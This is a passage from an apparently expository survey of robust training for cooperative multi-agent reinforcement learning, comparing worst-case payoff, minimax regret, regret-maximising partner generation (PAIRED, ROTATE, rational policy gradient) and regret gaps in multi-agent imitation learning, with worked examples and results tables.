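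These replies seem adequate for a planner with a known list of options, but a trained learner has a further problem. Its options are the fixed set of all policies possible in the game, but the designer knows only the best responses that training has found. If a longer search found that C is a better response to partner 2, the policy preferred under worst-case regret would switch from A to B. Worst-case payoff doesn't use best responses, so the discovery would not affect it.

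### Training against the worst mix of partners

Villin and colleagues turn both worst-case rules into training methods by adding an imaginary player who decides how often each partner appears. Write β(σ) for the probability of partner σ. The two games are

payoff: max over π, min over β of Σ β(σ) × u(π, σ)

regret: min over π, max over β of Σ β(σ) × gap(π, σ)

The imaginary player can put all the probability on one partner, so the worst mix is exactly as bad as the worst single partner. Villin and colleagues also prove that it does not matter which player commits first. Their proof treats a randomising policy as a mixture of deterministic ones, which doesn't quite work for one case they include, where the learner meets a copy of itself. In the two-object task, two copies that each toss a coin succeed half the time, but two copies of any deterministic policy always fail.

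The algorithm is called gradient descent-ascent. It starts with a random policy and equal probabilities, then repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the learner's payoff with each partner. For the regret game, subtract this from the payoff of a best response.
2. For the payoff game, lower each partner's probability in proportion to the learner's payoff. For the regret game, raise it in proportion to the gap. Then adjust the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
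3. Change the policy slightly to raise its average payoff with the current mix.

Suppose two partners are equally likely. The learner earns 2 with the first and 6 with the second, while best responses would earn 3 and 12, so its regrets are 1 and 6. With a step size of 0.05, the payoff game changes the partners' probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, while the regret game changes them to 0.375 and 0.625. When training ends, the algorithm returns the policy from a randomly chosen iteration.

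Villin and colleagues also give a guarantee for new partners that resemble the training partners. Suppose that for every new partner there is a training partner whose action probabilities differ from the new partner's by a total of less than ε in any situation. In a game of T steps with rewards of at most r, the lowest payoff with the new partners is less than εT²r/2 below the lowest payoff in training, and the largest regret grows by less than εT²r. These bounds are loose. For their prisoner's dilemma experiment they are 11.25 and 22.5, but no player can earn more than 15.

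### A guarantee of 3 points and a gap of 9

In the three-round prisoner's dilemma from the first section, the learners played with copies of themselves and with the nine hand-written policies. For the test, Villin and colleagues drew 512 random variations on the nine policies. "Average payoff" in the table means training with all partners equally likely.

| Training rule | Training: average payoff | Training: lowest payoff | Training: largest gap | Test: average payoff | Test: lowest payoff | Test: largest gap |
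|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case payoff | 7.69 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
| Minimax regret | 8.23 | 2.26 | 3.79 | 7.96 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| Average payoff | 8.54 | 2.00 | 4.97 | 8.07 | 2.48 | 5.63 |
| Self-play | 7.25 | 0.47 | 10.19 | 6.49 | 0.86 | 9.65 |
| No training (random actions) | 7.40 | 1.50 | 5.50 | 7.47 | 2.18 | 5.20 |

In training, each rule came out best on its own measure. Self-play did worse than random actions on every measure.

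The gap of 9.00 follows from the guarantee of 3.00. Nobody can earn more than 3 against an opponent who always defects, and earning 3 means defecting in all three rounds. A learner that does this also defects in every round against a copy of itself, because the copy's moves look just like the defector's. Each copy then earns 3 instead of the 12 it would have earned from mutual cooperation.

Villin and colleagues noticed another drawback of training for worst-case payoff. The imaginary player settled on the pure defector, so the learner never practised with cooperative partners and did not learn how to respond to them. The researchers suggest that another policy might keep the same guarantee with lower worst-case regret. Such a policy might well earn more on average, but its worst-case regret could not fall below 9 as long as a copy of the learner counts as a partner.

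### Why the payoff rule did better in the kitchen

The second experiment used a cooking game with two kitchens, in which each soup delivered earns 20 points. Villin and colleagues trained ten background policies with varying attitudes to risk and to other players' rewards, then used them as the learners' training partners. They tested the learners with ten new policies made in the same way, and with partners from Melting Pot, a public benchmark for multi-agent learning. The results are averages over three runs.

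| Partners and measure | Worst-case payoff | Minimax regret | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training partners: average payoff | 266.9 | 232.0 | 209.7 |
| Training partners: lowest payoff | 225.3 | 144.3 | 96.8 |
| Training partners: largest gap | 266.0 | 230.7 | 357.6 |
| New partners: average payoff | 195.7 | 172.2 | 151.4 |
| New partners: lowest payoff | 66.0 | 65.1 | 33.6 |
| New partners: largest gap | 266.4 | 248.2 | 327.1 |
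| Melting Pot partners: average payoff | 273.8 | 206.8 | 171.8 |
| Melting Pot partners: lowest payoff | 224.9 | 148.7 | 106.3 |
| Melting Pot partners: largest gap | 118.0 | 187.1 | 228.1 |

The payoff rule did better than minimax regret on seven of the nine measures. Minimax regret's largest gap was smaller with the training partners and the new partners, but both of its figures had standard errors of about 28, so neither lead is certain. With the Melting Pot partners, the payoff rule's largest gap was much smaller.

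Villin and colleagues suspect that the best responses, each trained for a quarter of the learner's budget, were too approximate. The estimated regret will probably be too low for a partner that is hard to learn with, so the regret rule will give the learner less practice with that partner. Estimating best responses for ten partners and the learner's own copy also takes nearly three times as many steps as training the learner, while the payoff rule doesn't need these estimates.

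The last column of the table suggests another explanation. The learner trained to maximize average payoff with its training partners should by definition score highest on that measure, but it came third. When all partners were equally likely, training made no progress with at least one partner in one kitchen. Villin and colleagues think that a changing mix of partners works like a curriculum and speeds up learning. The comparison therefore reflects how well each method trains as much as the objective it uses.

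The experiment also left out the case where regret has the clearest advantage. Villin and colleagues chose the background policies' preferences to make them cooperative, so probably none of them was a hopeless partner that the payoff rule would focus training on.

### Regret that no training can remove

Minimax regret can also concentrate training on gaps that no policy can remove, such as the one half in the two-object task. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows how this irreducible regret can stall learning. The paper studies single agents in training environments, or levels, that an adversary picks to maximise the agent's regret.

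In one example, some levels are T-shaped mazes with the goal at one of two ends, and the agent can't see which. Reaching the goal earns 1 and going to the wrong end earns −1. Any policy averages at most 0 across the two versions, so its regret is at least 1 in one of them. The other levels are ordinary mazes worth at most 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. The adversary therefore picks only the T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn. A policy that guesses evenly in the T-mazes satisfies minimax regret even if it never solves an ordinary maze.

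The same could happen if the two partners from the two-object task appeared alongside others whose gaps were smaller but reducible. Villin and colleagues' cooking experiments were partly protected against this because Villin and colleagues drew partners at random 5% of the time, regardless of the learned mix.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, solves a series of problems:

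1. Find a minimax regret policy and the levels on which the adversary settles.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour in every history that can occur on those levels.
3. Minimise the largest gap on the remaining levels, changing behaviour only in other histories.
4. Repeat until no levels are left.

The largest gap overall stays as small as before, and the largest gap on the remaining levels never rises from one step to the next. The gap on the remaining levels may still be larger than necessary, because the fixed behaviour can prevent the agent from reducing it further. This could matter more with partners than with mazes. An agent can often tell mazes apart at the start, but it may have to act before its partner has done anything informative. The partners with the largest irreducible gap would then determine the agent's opening moves with every partner.

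Beukman and colleagues tested an algorithm based on this idea, ReMiDi, in a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. The agent sometimes sees which one. The correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1, or 10 and −10 when the answer is hidden. Guessing when the answer is hidden has a gap of about 19.7, while the gap when it is visible is at most 2. Ordinary regret-based training therefore used hidden answers almost exclusively, and the agent did not learn to pull the correct lever even when it could see it. The agent trained with ReMiDi learned to do so every time.

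In four simulated walking tasks, ReMiDi scored between 193 and 344, compared with −50 to 126 for regret-based training. Training on worst-case payoff scored −49 to 148, so switching to it would not have solved the problem.

Beukman and colleagues designed all these tasks to have high irreducible regret. They say such regret has not been a major problem in most earlier benchmarks, partly because current methods measure regret imperfectly and so are less likely to keep selecting the same levels. Better estimates of best responses could therefore make stalling more common. ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories can occur on which levels. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their tasks, but it would be hard to do for a large set of partners.

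### Best responses to a population of partners

Much recent work keeps the average-payoff rule and tries to improve the training partners or the learner's ability to recognise them. A best response to a population is the policy with the highest average payoff when training draws partners evenly from it. If nine of ten partners follow the same convention, this policy will mostly suit that convention. Worst-case rules avoid this problem because adding identical partners doesn't change the worst case.

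Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, correct the imbalance by grouping partners by how well they perform together, then sampling each group equally often. In a game with a deliberately skewed population, this raised the learner's score by up to 40% when it was paired with an even mix of partners.

They also point out that a learner trained only with inflexible partners learns to adopt whatever convention its partner starts with, even if the partner could have switched to a better one. ConventionPlay therefore adds training partners that can each adapt to some conventions but not all. The learner then learns to try a better convention first and adopt its partner's if the partner does not respond. The table gives scores for tasks in which every convention has a different value, with the better of the other methods' results in the last column.

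| Task | Partners | ConventionPlay | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing matching actions | Fixed convention | 36.6 | 37.4 |
| Choosing matching actions | Adaptive | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Fixed convention | 60.6 | 56.5 |
| Meeting at a landmark | Adaptive | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building an object with tools | Fixed convention | 44.7 | 44.3 |
| Building an object with tools | Adaptive | 53.7 | 14.5 |

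Testing a partner takes time. With a partner stuck on the worst convention in the matching game, the ConventionPlay learner tried alternatives for three to six of the 20 rounds, while most other learners adopted the partner's convention within three. Sriraman and colleagues put the loss with inflexible partners at no more than 5%. The loss was larger in a version of the building task where only some conventions were better than others. ConventionPlay scored 74.3 there, against 81.3 for the best other method, although results varied a lot between runs.

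*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) trains a single policy that takes the partner's type as an input. The method sorts recorded play into clusters of similar strategies, generates partners from each cluster, and trains the learner with them. During a game, the learner predicts its partner's next action under each cluster and compares the predictions with what the partner does. It then chooses a cluster with fixed share, a no-regret algorithm whose comparator can switch clusters a limited number of times, so the learner can adapt if its partner changes strategy partway through. The paper reports better results than existing methods in a modified Overcooked, with human and artificial partners.

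This algorithm's regret measures errors in predicting the partner, so low regret means only that the learner predicts its partner about as well as the best sequence of clusters would. Cooperative regret may still be large if no cluster resembles the partner, or if the learner has not learned a good response to the cluster it picks.

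## Training partners to maximise regret, and the problem of sabotage

The methods in the previous section start from a list of partners, so a learner prepares only for the kinds of partner its designer thought to include. Another approach trains a second system to produce partners and rewards it when the learner falls far short of a best response to them. The learner trains to close the gap, the second system looks for a new one, and the process repeats.

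### Mazes that maximise regret

The idea comes from work on training environments. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted to train agents on mazes without designing the mazes by hand. Placing walls at random rarely produces anything like a maze. Training an adversary to build mazes in which the agent scores badly doesn't work either, because the adversary can wall off the goal, and the agent learns nothing from an impossible maze.

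Their method, PAIRED, trains three agents. An adversary builds a maze, and then a protagonist and an antagonist each try to solve it. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to end up with, and the antagonist stands in for a best response:

regret = antagonist's return − protagonist's return

The adversary and the antagonist train to raise the regret, and the protagonist trains to lower it. In an impossible maze the antagonist and the protagonist both earn nothing, so the regret is zero. The adversary therefore has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If quicker solutions earn more, its best choice is the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails, because the antagonist earns most there. As the protagonist improves, the mazes have to get harder.

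Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist learns a minimax regret policy if training reaches a certain kind of equilibrium. The proof treats the adversary and the antagonist as one player, whose payoff is the regret. The protagonist's payoff is minus the regret, so this is a two-player zero-sum game, and the protagonist's equilibrium policy minimises worst-case regret.

This requires that the adversary and the antagonist can't gain even by changing their policies together. Suppose the antagonist has only learned to turn left. The adversary gains nothing by building a maze that needs a right turn, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to turn right while no maze needs it. But if both changed, the regret might rise. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every maze. Training also isn't guaranteed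 to reach an equilibrium.

In the two hardest hand-designed mazes, PAIRED's protagonist reached the goal in 40% and 18% of attempts. An agent trained on mazes designed to minimise its return succeeded in 10% and 0%, and one trained on random mazes never reached the goal in either.

### From mazes to partners

When the learner is training for teamwork, a partner replaces the maze. The partner trains to maximise the learner's regret, a second agent trains as the partner's best response, and the learner trains to do well with the partner.

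Other researchers arrived at a similar objective by looking for diverse partners. *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity* (2022) starts from the observation that partners with the same best response differ only superficially, because a learner can treat them alike. Its method, BRDiv, trains several pairs, each made up of a partner and its best response. The return within a pair is called self-play, and the return when a partner meets another pair's best response is called cross-play. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) gives the objective for each partner as

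(1 + 2w) × self-play return − w × (sum of cross-play returns)

and sets w to 0.5. With two pairs, this equals w × (self-play − cross-play) + (1 + w) × self-play. The first part is the regret of the other pair's best response, and the second is a bonus for partners with whom somebody can do well.

CoMeDi, from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains one partner at a time. It rewards each new partner for scoring highly in self-play and badly with the earlier partner most compatible with it. The computation required by BRDiv and CoMeDi grows with the square of the number of partners. Both methods also produce all their partners before the learner starts training, so the partners do not target the learner's weaknesses.

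### What a wide gap can mean

A learner may have large regret because it doesn't know its partner's convention. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, found an example in Cramped Room, one of the kitchens in Overcooked. A policy trained by self-play earned 240 points with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with a partner that moved round the kitchen in the opposite direction. Practising with that partner would teach the policy something useful.

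A partner can also widen the gap by ruining the game. In the same kitchen, CoMeDi's partners cooperated within their pairs, but stood in front of the plate dispenser when they played with someone else. Nobody can serve soup without a plate, so a learner can't improve the result once the partner stands there.

To sabotage strangers but not its best response, a partner has to recognise whom it is with. One way is a handshake, an arbitrary opening move that only its best response makes. CoMeDi was designed to prevent handshakes through mixed-play, a part of training in which the partner's companion switches at random between its best response and an earlier partner. The best response then takes over for the rest of the episode. The partner can therefore no longer tell from an odd situation that it has met a stranger, and sabotage may reduce its own return.

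Mixed-play doesn't help if a player can ruin the game without recognising its partner. Lauffer and colleagues give an example of a single-move game in which both players receive the payoff shown.

| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner plays A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Learner plays B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the learner always plays B. If its partner plays C, the gap is 1, which shows that the learner should sometimes play A. If the partner plays D, the gap is 1.9, because a best response earns 0.9 and the learner earns −1. A regret-maximising partner therefore picks D, even though D earns less than C whatever the learner does. The best response to D is also A, so the learner learns nothing from D that it wouldn't learn from C.

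BRDiv's bonus for self-play is too small to prevent this. If the other pair plays B and E, the objective gives 2 × 1 − 0.5 × 0 = 2 for C and 2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.3 for D. C would score higher only if w were below 0.125.

### Sabotage as a property of the objective

In the ROTATE paper, Wang and colleagues call a partner incompetent from a given state if even its best possible companion would earn little from there. They say a training objective rewards sabotage if a partner can raise its score under that objective by becoming incompetent in states it reaches with the learner.

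Their example is a robot chef in a kitchen with a single narrow corridor. The robot cooks well, but if anyone comes too close, it makes a safety stop and blocks the corridor for the rest of the episode, so nobody can finish a dish. A partner playing the best response to the robot keeps clear, and the two do well together. A designer who cares about safety might have produced this robot, with the blocked corridor as a side effect. Training the robot to maximise a learner's regret might have produced the same behaviour, because the learner keeps coming too close, but only the regret objective rewards sabotage.

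Under this definition, a partner can give the learner a very low return without sabotaging it. The self-play policy scores almost nothing with the cook who goes round the kitchen the other way, but a policy that followed that cook's convention could take over from it at almost any moment and do well.

### A bonus for competence

The simplest objective for a partner is the learner's regret measured from the start of the episode. In the game with X and Y from the first section, where X always earns the team 5 and Y earns it at most 1, this objective selects Y. ROTATE's first modification is a bonus for competence:

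score = gap from the start + λ × best response's return from the start

If the learner always gets Y wrong, Y scores 1 + λ and X scores 5λ, so any λ above 1/4 makes the partner pick X.

A general bound follows in a few steps. Let B be the return of a best response to the chosen partner, and L the learner's return with it, so the partner's score is B − L + λB. Let M be the highest return that any partner achieves with its best response. A partner that achieves M scores at least λM, because its gap can't be negative. The partner with the highest score must therefore satisfy (1 + λ)B − L ≥ λM. If m is the lowest return that any partner could inflict on the learner, L is at least m, and so

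B ≥ (λM + m) / (λ + 1)

This is Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1. If returns range from 0 to 10 and the designer requires a competence of 8, λ has to be at least 4, since (4 × 10 + 0) / 5 = 8. To guarantee 9, λ has to be at least 9, and to guarantee 9.9, it has to be at least 99. With a weight that large, the partner gains little from finding the learner's weaknesses.

The theorem concerns only what the best response earns from the start, and the robot chef's best response never triggers the safety stop. Suppose the best response earns 5 in each half of an episode, while the learner earns 3 in each half if the robot keeps working. If the learner comes too close exactly half-way through, the stop reduces the learner's total from 6 to 3, and the gap between the best response and the learner rises from 4 to 7. The bonus is 10λ with or without the stop, so the stop raises the robot's score by 3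 however large λ is.

### Regret from every visited state

ROTATE's full objective therefore also measures the gap from later states. It uses the states that the partner visits with the learner (cross-play states) and the states it visits with its best response (self-play states):

score = average gap from cross-play states + average gap from self-play states + λ₁ × best response's average return from cross-play states + λ₂ × best response's average return from self-play states

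Here "best response" means a policy that does as well as possible from each of these states, even those it would never reach itself.

Two states from each kind of episode, the start and the half-way point, are enough to show the effect on the robot chef. Half-way through an episode with the learner, the robot has just stopped, so neither the learner nor the best response can earn anything more. Half-way through an episode with the best response, the robot is still working. If the learner takes over then, it stops the robot at once and earns 0, whereas the best response would earn 5.

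| | Robot keeps working | Robot makes the safety stop |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from cross-play states | 3 | 3.5 |
| Average gap from self-play states | 3 | 6 |
| Best response's average return from cross-play states | 7.5 | 5 |
| Best response's average return from self-play states | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Stopping still increases the gaps by 3.5 in total, but now it also reduces the bonus by 2.5λ₁, so it is no longer worthwhile once λ₁ is above 1.4. In this example, the competence bonus on cross-play states can therefore remove the incentive to stop, but measuring regret from more states does not, and λ₂ makes no difference.

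Theorem 2 extends the earlier bound to this objective. Write Λ for λ₁ + λ₂. For a partner with the highest possible score, a weighted average of the best response's returns from visited states is at least

(Λ × M′ + 2 × m′) / (Λ + 2)

M′ is the highest average return that any partner and its best response achieve over the states that partner visits, and m′ is the lowest average return that any partner could cause the learner to receive. If M′ is 10 and m′ is 0, guaranteeing an average return of 8 requires weights that add up to 8.

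Because the bound is an average, a partner can still be useless in a few states if it is good enough in the others. Wang and colleagues defined the partners a learner should expect by their competence from the start of an episode, but the theorem no longer guarantees a particular level of that competence. It also assumes an exact maximiser, which training may not find. Wang and colleagues have no theoretical explanation of why more competent partners should be better for training.

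### ROTATE's training loop

ROTATE repeats the following steps:

1. Freeze the learner, and create a new partner and a new best response with random parameters.
2. Let the partner play full episodes with the best response and with the learner. Also let the best response take over from states the learner reached, and the learner take over from states the best response reached.
3. Train the best response to maximise its return and the partner to maximise the score above, collecting fresh episodes as they change.
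4. Add the finished partner to a buffer that holds all the earlier ones.
5. Train the learner to maximise its return with partners drawn evenly from the buffer.

The takeovers make handshakes less useful, because play with either companion may now follow any state. If a simulator can't jump to a chosen state, the companions can swap at a random moment instead. Swapping is harder when agents need to remember earlier observations, since a companion that joins halfway through has missed them. In the main experiments, partners and best responses act on the current state alone, and only the learner remembers the episode, so that it can work out who it is playing with.

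The loop uses regret only to train the partners, because the learner can train on its return when the buffer is fixed. The learner draws its partners evenly from the buffer, so the loop does not quite solve the minimax regret problem that motivates it. Wang and colleagues chose even sampling because a learner that concentrated on the worst partners might keep practising with those on whom it can't reduce its regret. They argue that the learner still has to work on its weaknesses, because the partner generator can always produce another partner with a convention it handles badly.

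Without the buffer, the learner trains only with the newest partner and may forget the earlier ones. Removing the buffer lowered the results in five of Wang and colleagues' six tasks.

### The sabotage game

Wang and colleagues first tested the objective in a small game built to make sabotage easy. Two players each choose H, T or S in up to five rounds. They earn 1 if both choose H or both choose T, and 0 if one chooses H and the other T. If either chooses S, they get −1 and the game ends. The four pairs of actions without S let the game continue, so there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 histories after which the players still have to choose.

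A learner that starts with H and then copies its partner's last move earns 0 and then four points with a partner that always plays T. A best response would earn 5, so the gap is 1. If the partner instead switches to S as soon as the first moves differ, the learner ends up with −1 and the gap rises to 6. The best response still earns 5, so a competence bonus measured from the start doesn't change. The learner's ability to adapt no longer helps it, because the outcome depends entirely on the first move.

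When partners maximised regret from the start without a bonus, the last partner in training played S almost certainly after more than a third of the 341 histories. With ROTATE's objective, the probability of S was close to zero after all of them. Wang and colleagues also varied the weights:

| Objective | Weights | Average probability of S |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from the start, with bonus | λ = 5 | 0.21 |
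| Regret from visited states, with bonus | λ₁ = 0, λ₂ = 5 | 0.08 |
| Regret from visited states, with bonus | λ₁ = 3, λ₂ = 0 | 0 |

A partner choosing at random would score 0.33 on this measure. As in the robot chef example, the bonus on cross-play states had the stronger effect, although here a large enough bonus on self-play states also worked. The averages weight every history equally, including those that rarely occur in play, so they show what the partners learned to do rather than how often that behaviour would harm a learner.

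### Results with unfamiliar partners

The main experiments used five Overcooked kitchens and Level-Based Foraging, a task in which two agents must stand at the same piece of food to collect it. Each task had 9 to 13 test partners. Some were trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, some were trained with BRDiv, and Wang and colleagues wrote the others by hand. The table gives average returns before normalisation.

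| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | PAIRED | BRDiv | Return-minimising partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging (% of food) | 89.5 | 85.8 | 63.8 | 77.2 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 85.8 | 100.3 | 107.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 186.2 | 175.0 | 258.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 75.3 | 44.8 | 64.6 |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 101.6 | 66.8 | 77.9 |
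| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 50.5 | 87.2 | 36.3 |

ROTATE had the highest average in five of the six tasks. It also beat two further methods in all six. But its lead over CoMeDi in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination was small, at less than 4 points per episode, or about a fifth of a soup.

In Asymmetric Advantages, training with partners that minimise the learner's return worked slightly better. Each cook there has its own complete kitchen, so even a hostile partner can't stop the learner from cooking, and the learner becomes good at working alone. The same method did worst in Level-Based Foraging, where no agent can collect food alone.

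ROTATE's learner also did poorly with some partners despite high average scores. With its worst test partner in Cramped Room, it reached only 34% of the best known result, although the other methods' worst results there were even lower.

PAIRED's poor results are weak evidence about its objective, because the adapted version trains all three agents at the same pace and keeps no buffer. Changing only the partner's objective inside ROTATE gives a better comparison. When the partner maximised plain regret measured from the start state, the learner did worse than with ROTATE's own objective in every task except Asymmetric Advantages. Adding the competence bonus, also measured from the start state, narrowed the difference in four of the six tasks. Wang and colleagues accept that this simpler bonus was enough to reduce sabotage in these tasks, so the main evidence for measuring regret from every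 visited state comes from the small game designed to show its benefit.

More competent partners were not always better. As the competence weights increased, the learner generally received more reward with its training partners. But with the test partners, intermediate weights worked best in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, and higher weights in the other three tasks. A designer would have to find the right weights for each task by trial and error.

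Wang and colleagues also tested the learners with policies that imitate recorded human players. ROTATE had the highest average in only two of the five kitchens, though it was close to the best in the others. Its advantage was consistency, as its lowest score was 61% of what two copies of the imitation policy earned together, while CoMeDi fell to 43% in one kitchen and PAIRED to 32% in another. Imitation policies are a limited substitute for people, who would adapt to the learner as they got to know it.

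To check the generated partners for handshakes, Wang and colleagues replaced a growing share of the best response's actions with random ones. A partner that depended on a handshake should abruptly stop cooperating as that share rises. Instead, the average return in Counter Circuit fell gradually, from 140.6 with no random actions to 102.3 when half were random and 16.3 when all were. The partners in that kitchen had learned recognisable conventions, such as passing onions over the counter, and none blocked or hoarded anything. In Level-Based Foraging, however, 2 of the 30 partners had learned to stand idle and earned nothing with anyone.

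### Partners that are best responses to someone

Lauffer and colleagues instead propose letting a partner pursue any adversarial objective, provided its policy is a best response to at least one policy that somebody might play. In the single-move game above, this rule excludes D, because C earns more than D against every mix of A and B. It doesn't exclude C, which is the best response to A. In a two-player zero-sum game the rule changes nothing, since the most damaging opponent is already a best response to the learner.

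The rule is hard to enforce directly in training, so their method, rational policy gradient, gives each partner a manipulator. The partner trains only to maximise its own return with the manipulator. The manipulator chooses its behaviour so that the partner, after learning from it, does badly with the learner. Like LOLA from the earlier section on opponent shaping, the manipulator must calculate how its policy affects the partner's next learning step. The designers discard the manipulators after training. Partners also train a little with the agents they will later meet, so that a manipulator can't succeed just by keeping them unprepared.

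In Cramped Room, CoMeDi's policies scored 220 within pairs and 2 across pairs. With manipulators, policies trained for diversity scored 240 both within and across pairs. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that the kitchen has very little real diversity and that the low cross-play scores came from sabotage. But some of the improvement may come from the practice across pairs, since a rational partner could still reduce a fixed self-play policy to 4.6 points in that kitchen.

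Lauffer and colleagues also applied the rule to PAIRED in STORM, a game in which two agents collect coins and score if their colours match. With ordinary PAIRED training, the learner's average reward was only 0.13 because its partner learned to sabotage. Training with manipulators raised the average to 0.93. The researchers then trained new partners to maximise the learner's regret, subject to the same rule. The learner trained with manipulators still earned 0.84, while a self-play policy's reward fell from 0.98 to 0.16. Training with manipulators took about three times as long in the diversity experiments, and the researchers can't guarantee that the resulting partners satisfy the rule.

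Neither remedy implies the other. A partner that plays D in the single-move game is competent, because a companion who plays A earns 0.9 out of a possible 1, but it is not a best response to anyone. The robot chef may be a best response to a companion who keeps clear, because its safety stop never happens with that companion and so doesn't reduce its reward. But the stop makes the robot incompetent in states that a clumsier learner reaches.

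Lauffer and colleagues' rule also has a loophole in games that one player can end. In the sabotage game, if one player chooses S in the first round, both get −1 whatever the other does. Every policy, including one that plays S, is a best response to a player who always chooses S, so the rule excludes nothing. Training with manipulators might avoid such partners anyway, because a manipulator that always plays S gives its partner no reason to learn one action over another. ROTATE's competence bonus addresses the case directly because no companion can earn anything from a partner that is about to end the game.

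## Objectives that count another party's gap

PAIRED and ROTATE reward one agent when another falls far short of a best response. An objective can also reward an agent for keeping another party's shortfall small. Designers might score a navigation app by how much drivers could gain by ignoring its directions, or an assistant by how far its user falls short of a good result.

### Why drivers might ignore a well-trained app

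*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator that recommends an action to each of several self-interested agents at every step. The mediator doesn't know the agents' payoffs, so it learns from demonstrations by an expert mediator, such as an earlier version of the same system. Each agent sees only its own recommendation and can disobey it.

Write Jᵢ(m) for agent i's expected payoff when everyone obeys mediator m. Write Jᵢ(m, φ) for its payoff when the others obey and agent i follows φ, a rule that gives its action for every state and recommendation. Then

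value gap = max over i of [Jᵢ(expert) − Jᵢ(learner)]

regret of m = max over i and φ of [Jᵢ(m, φ) − Jᵢ(m)]

regret gap = regret of the learner − regret of the expert

A mediator with zero regret produces a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by disobeying.

With one agent, the two gaps are equal because the agent's best possible payoff is the same whichever mediator it ignores, so that payoff cancels. With several agents, the payoff doesn't cancel, because a disobedient agent still plays with obedient ones, whose actions depend on the mediator.

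In a game from Tang and colleagues' proof, two agents receive the same payoffs, and each can take action 1, 2 or 3. At the start, the expert recommends action 1 to both, which leads to a road that pays nothing. If agent 1 plays 2 while agent 2 plays 1, they reach a junction instead. Repeating that pair of actions at the junction leads to a road that pays each agent 1 per step, and any other pair leads back to the unpaid road. The expert would recommend action 3 to both at the junction, but obedient agents never get there, so the demonstrations don't show this. Suppose the learner copies the expert at the start and recommends action 1 to both at the junction. In a game of 12 steps, the payoffs to each agent are:

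| | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents obey | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1 always plays 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Regret | 0 | 10 |

The value gap is 0 and the regret gap is 10. More demonstrations would not help, because none of them would include the junction.

The regret gap ranks the expert above the learner here, but the agents seem to have no reason to prefer the expert. They earn the same under both mediators if they obey, and under the learner both gain 10 if agent 1 disobeys. The expert has no regret only because its recommendation at the junction blocks the one profitable route. The same problem arose in the first section, where a learner closed a gap by lowering the benchmark.

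A regret gap of zero doesn't guarantee equal payoffs either. In the earlier coordination game, both players get 2 if they go left together and 1 if they go right together. An expert that recommends left and a learner that recommends right both have zero regret, but the value gap is 1. Tang and colleagues prove that the value gap must also be zero if the regret gap is zero for every possible payoff function and the agents may use any deviation. This is because, for any combination of state and actions, one possible payoff function gives everyone −1 when that combination occurs and 0 otherwise. Any agent can avoid the −1 by disobeying, so regret equals the expected number of times the combination occurs. If both mediators have equal regret for every such payoff function, every combination must occur equally often under both.

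The regret gap also compares only the largest regret under each mediator, which may belong to different agents. If driver 1 could save five minutes by disobeying the expert, and driver 2 could save five by disobeying the learner, the regret gap is zero even though driver 2 has a new reason to disobey. This can't happen if the expert's regret is zero.

### MALICE and BLADES

To match the expert's regret, a learner has to know what the expert would recommend after a deviation. Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that get this information in different ways.

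MALICE assumes that the expert's demonstrations visit every state with at least some probability β. It repeats these steps:

1. For every agent and every possible deviation, simulate the current mediator and record which states the agents reach.
2. Reweight the demonstrations to match. If a deviation leads to some state ten times as often as the expert's play does, the expert's recommendations there count ten times as much.
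3. Find the deviation for which the learner disagrees most with the reweighted demonstrations, and update the learner with a no-regret algorithm to reduce that disagreement.

BLADES needs an expert it can query during training, but it doesn't need the demonstrations to cover every state. It simulates the same deviations, queries the expert for recommendations in the resulting states, and trains on the answers. In the junction game, MALICE's assumption fails because the expert never visits the junction. BLADES would query the expert there and learn to recommend action 3.

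The guarantees also depend on u, the most that a single joint action can cost or gain an agent when the others follow the expert afterwards. Tang and colleagues expect u to be small in route planning, where a driver who misses an exit can recover within a fixed time. If the game has H steps and ε is the learner's error, the bounds are proportional to:

| Method | Requirement | Bound on the regret gap |
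|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert's recommendations | Demonstrations of every state | εuH/β |
| MALICE | Demonstrations of every state | εuH |
| BLADES | An expert who answers questions | εuH |

With 1,000 states, β can be at most 0.001. If H is 100, u is 5 and ε is 0.001, the bound for copying is at least 500, ignoring constants, while the bound for MALICE is 0.5. Payoffs in this setting lie between −1 and 1 per step, so no deviation can gain more than 200 and a bound of 500 is useless. But for copying, ε is the average disagreement in states the expert visits, while for MALICE and BLADES it is the average in states that the worst deviation leads to, which can be 1/β times as large. Part of the improvement therefore comes from assuming that training succeeds at a harder task.

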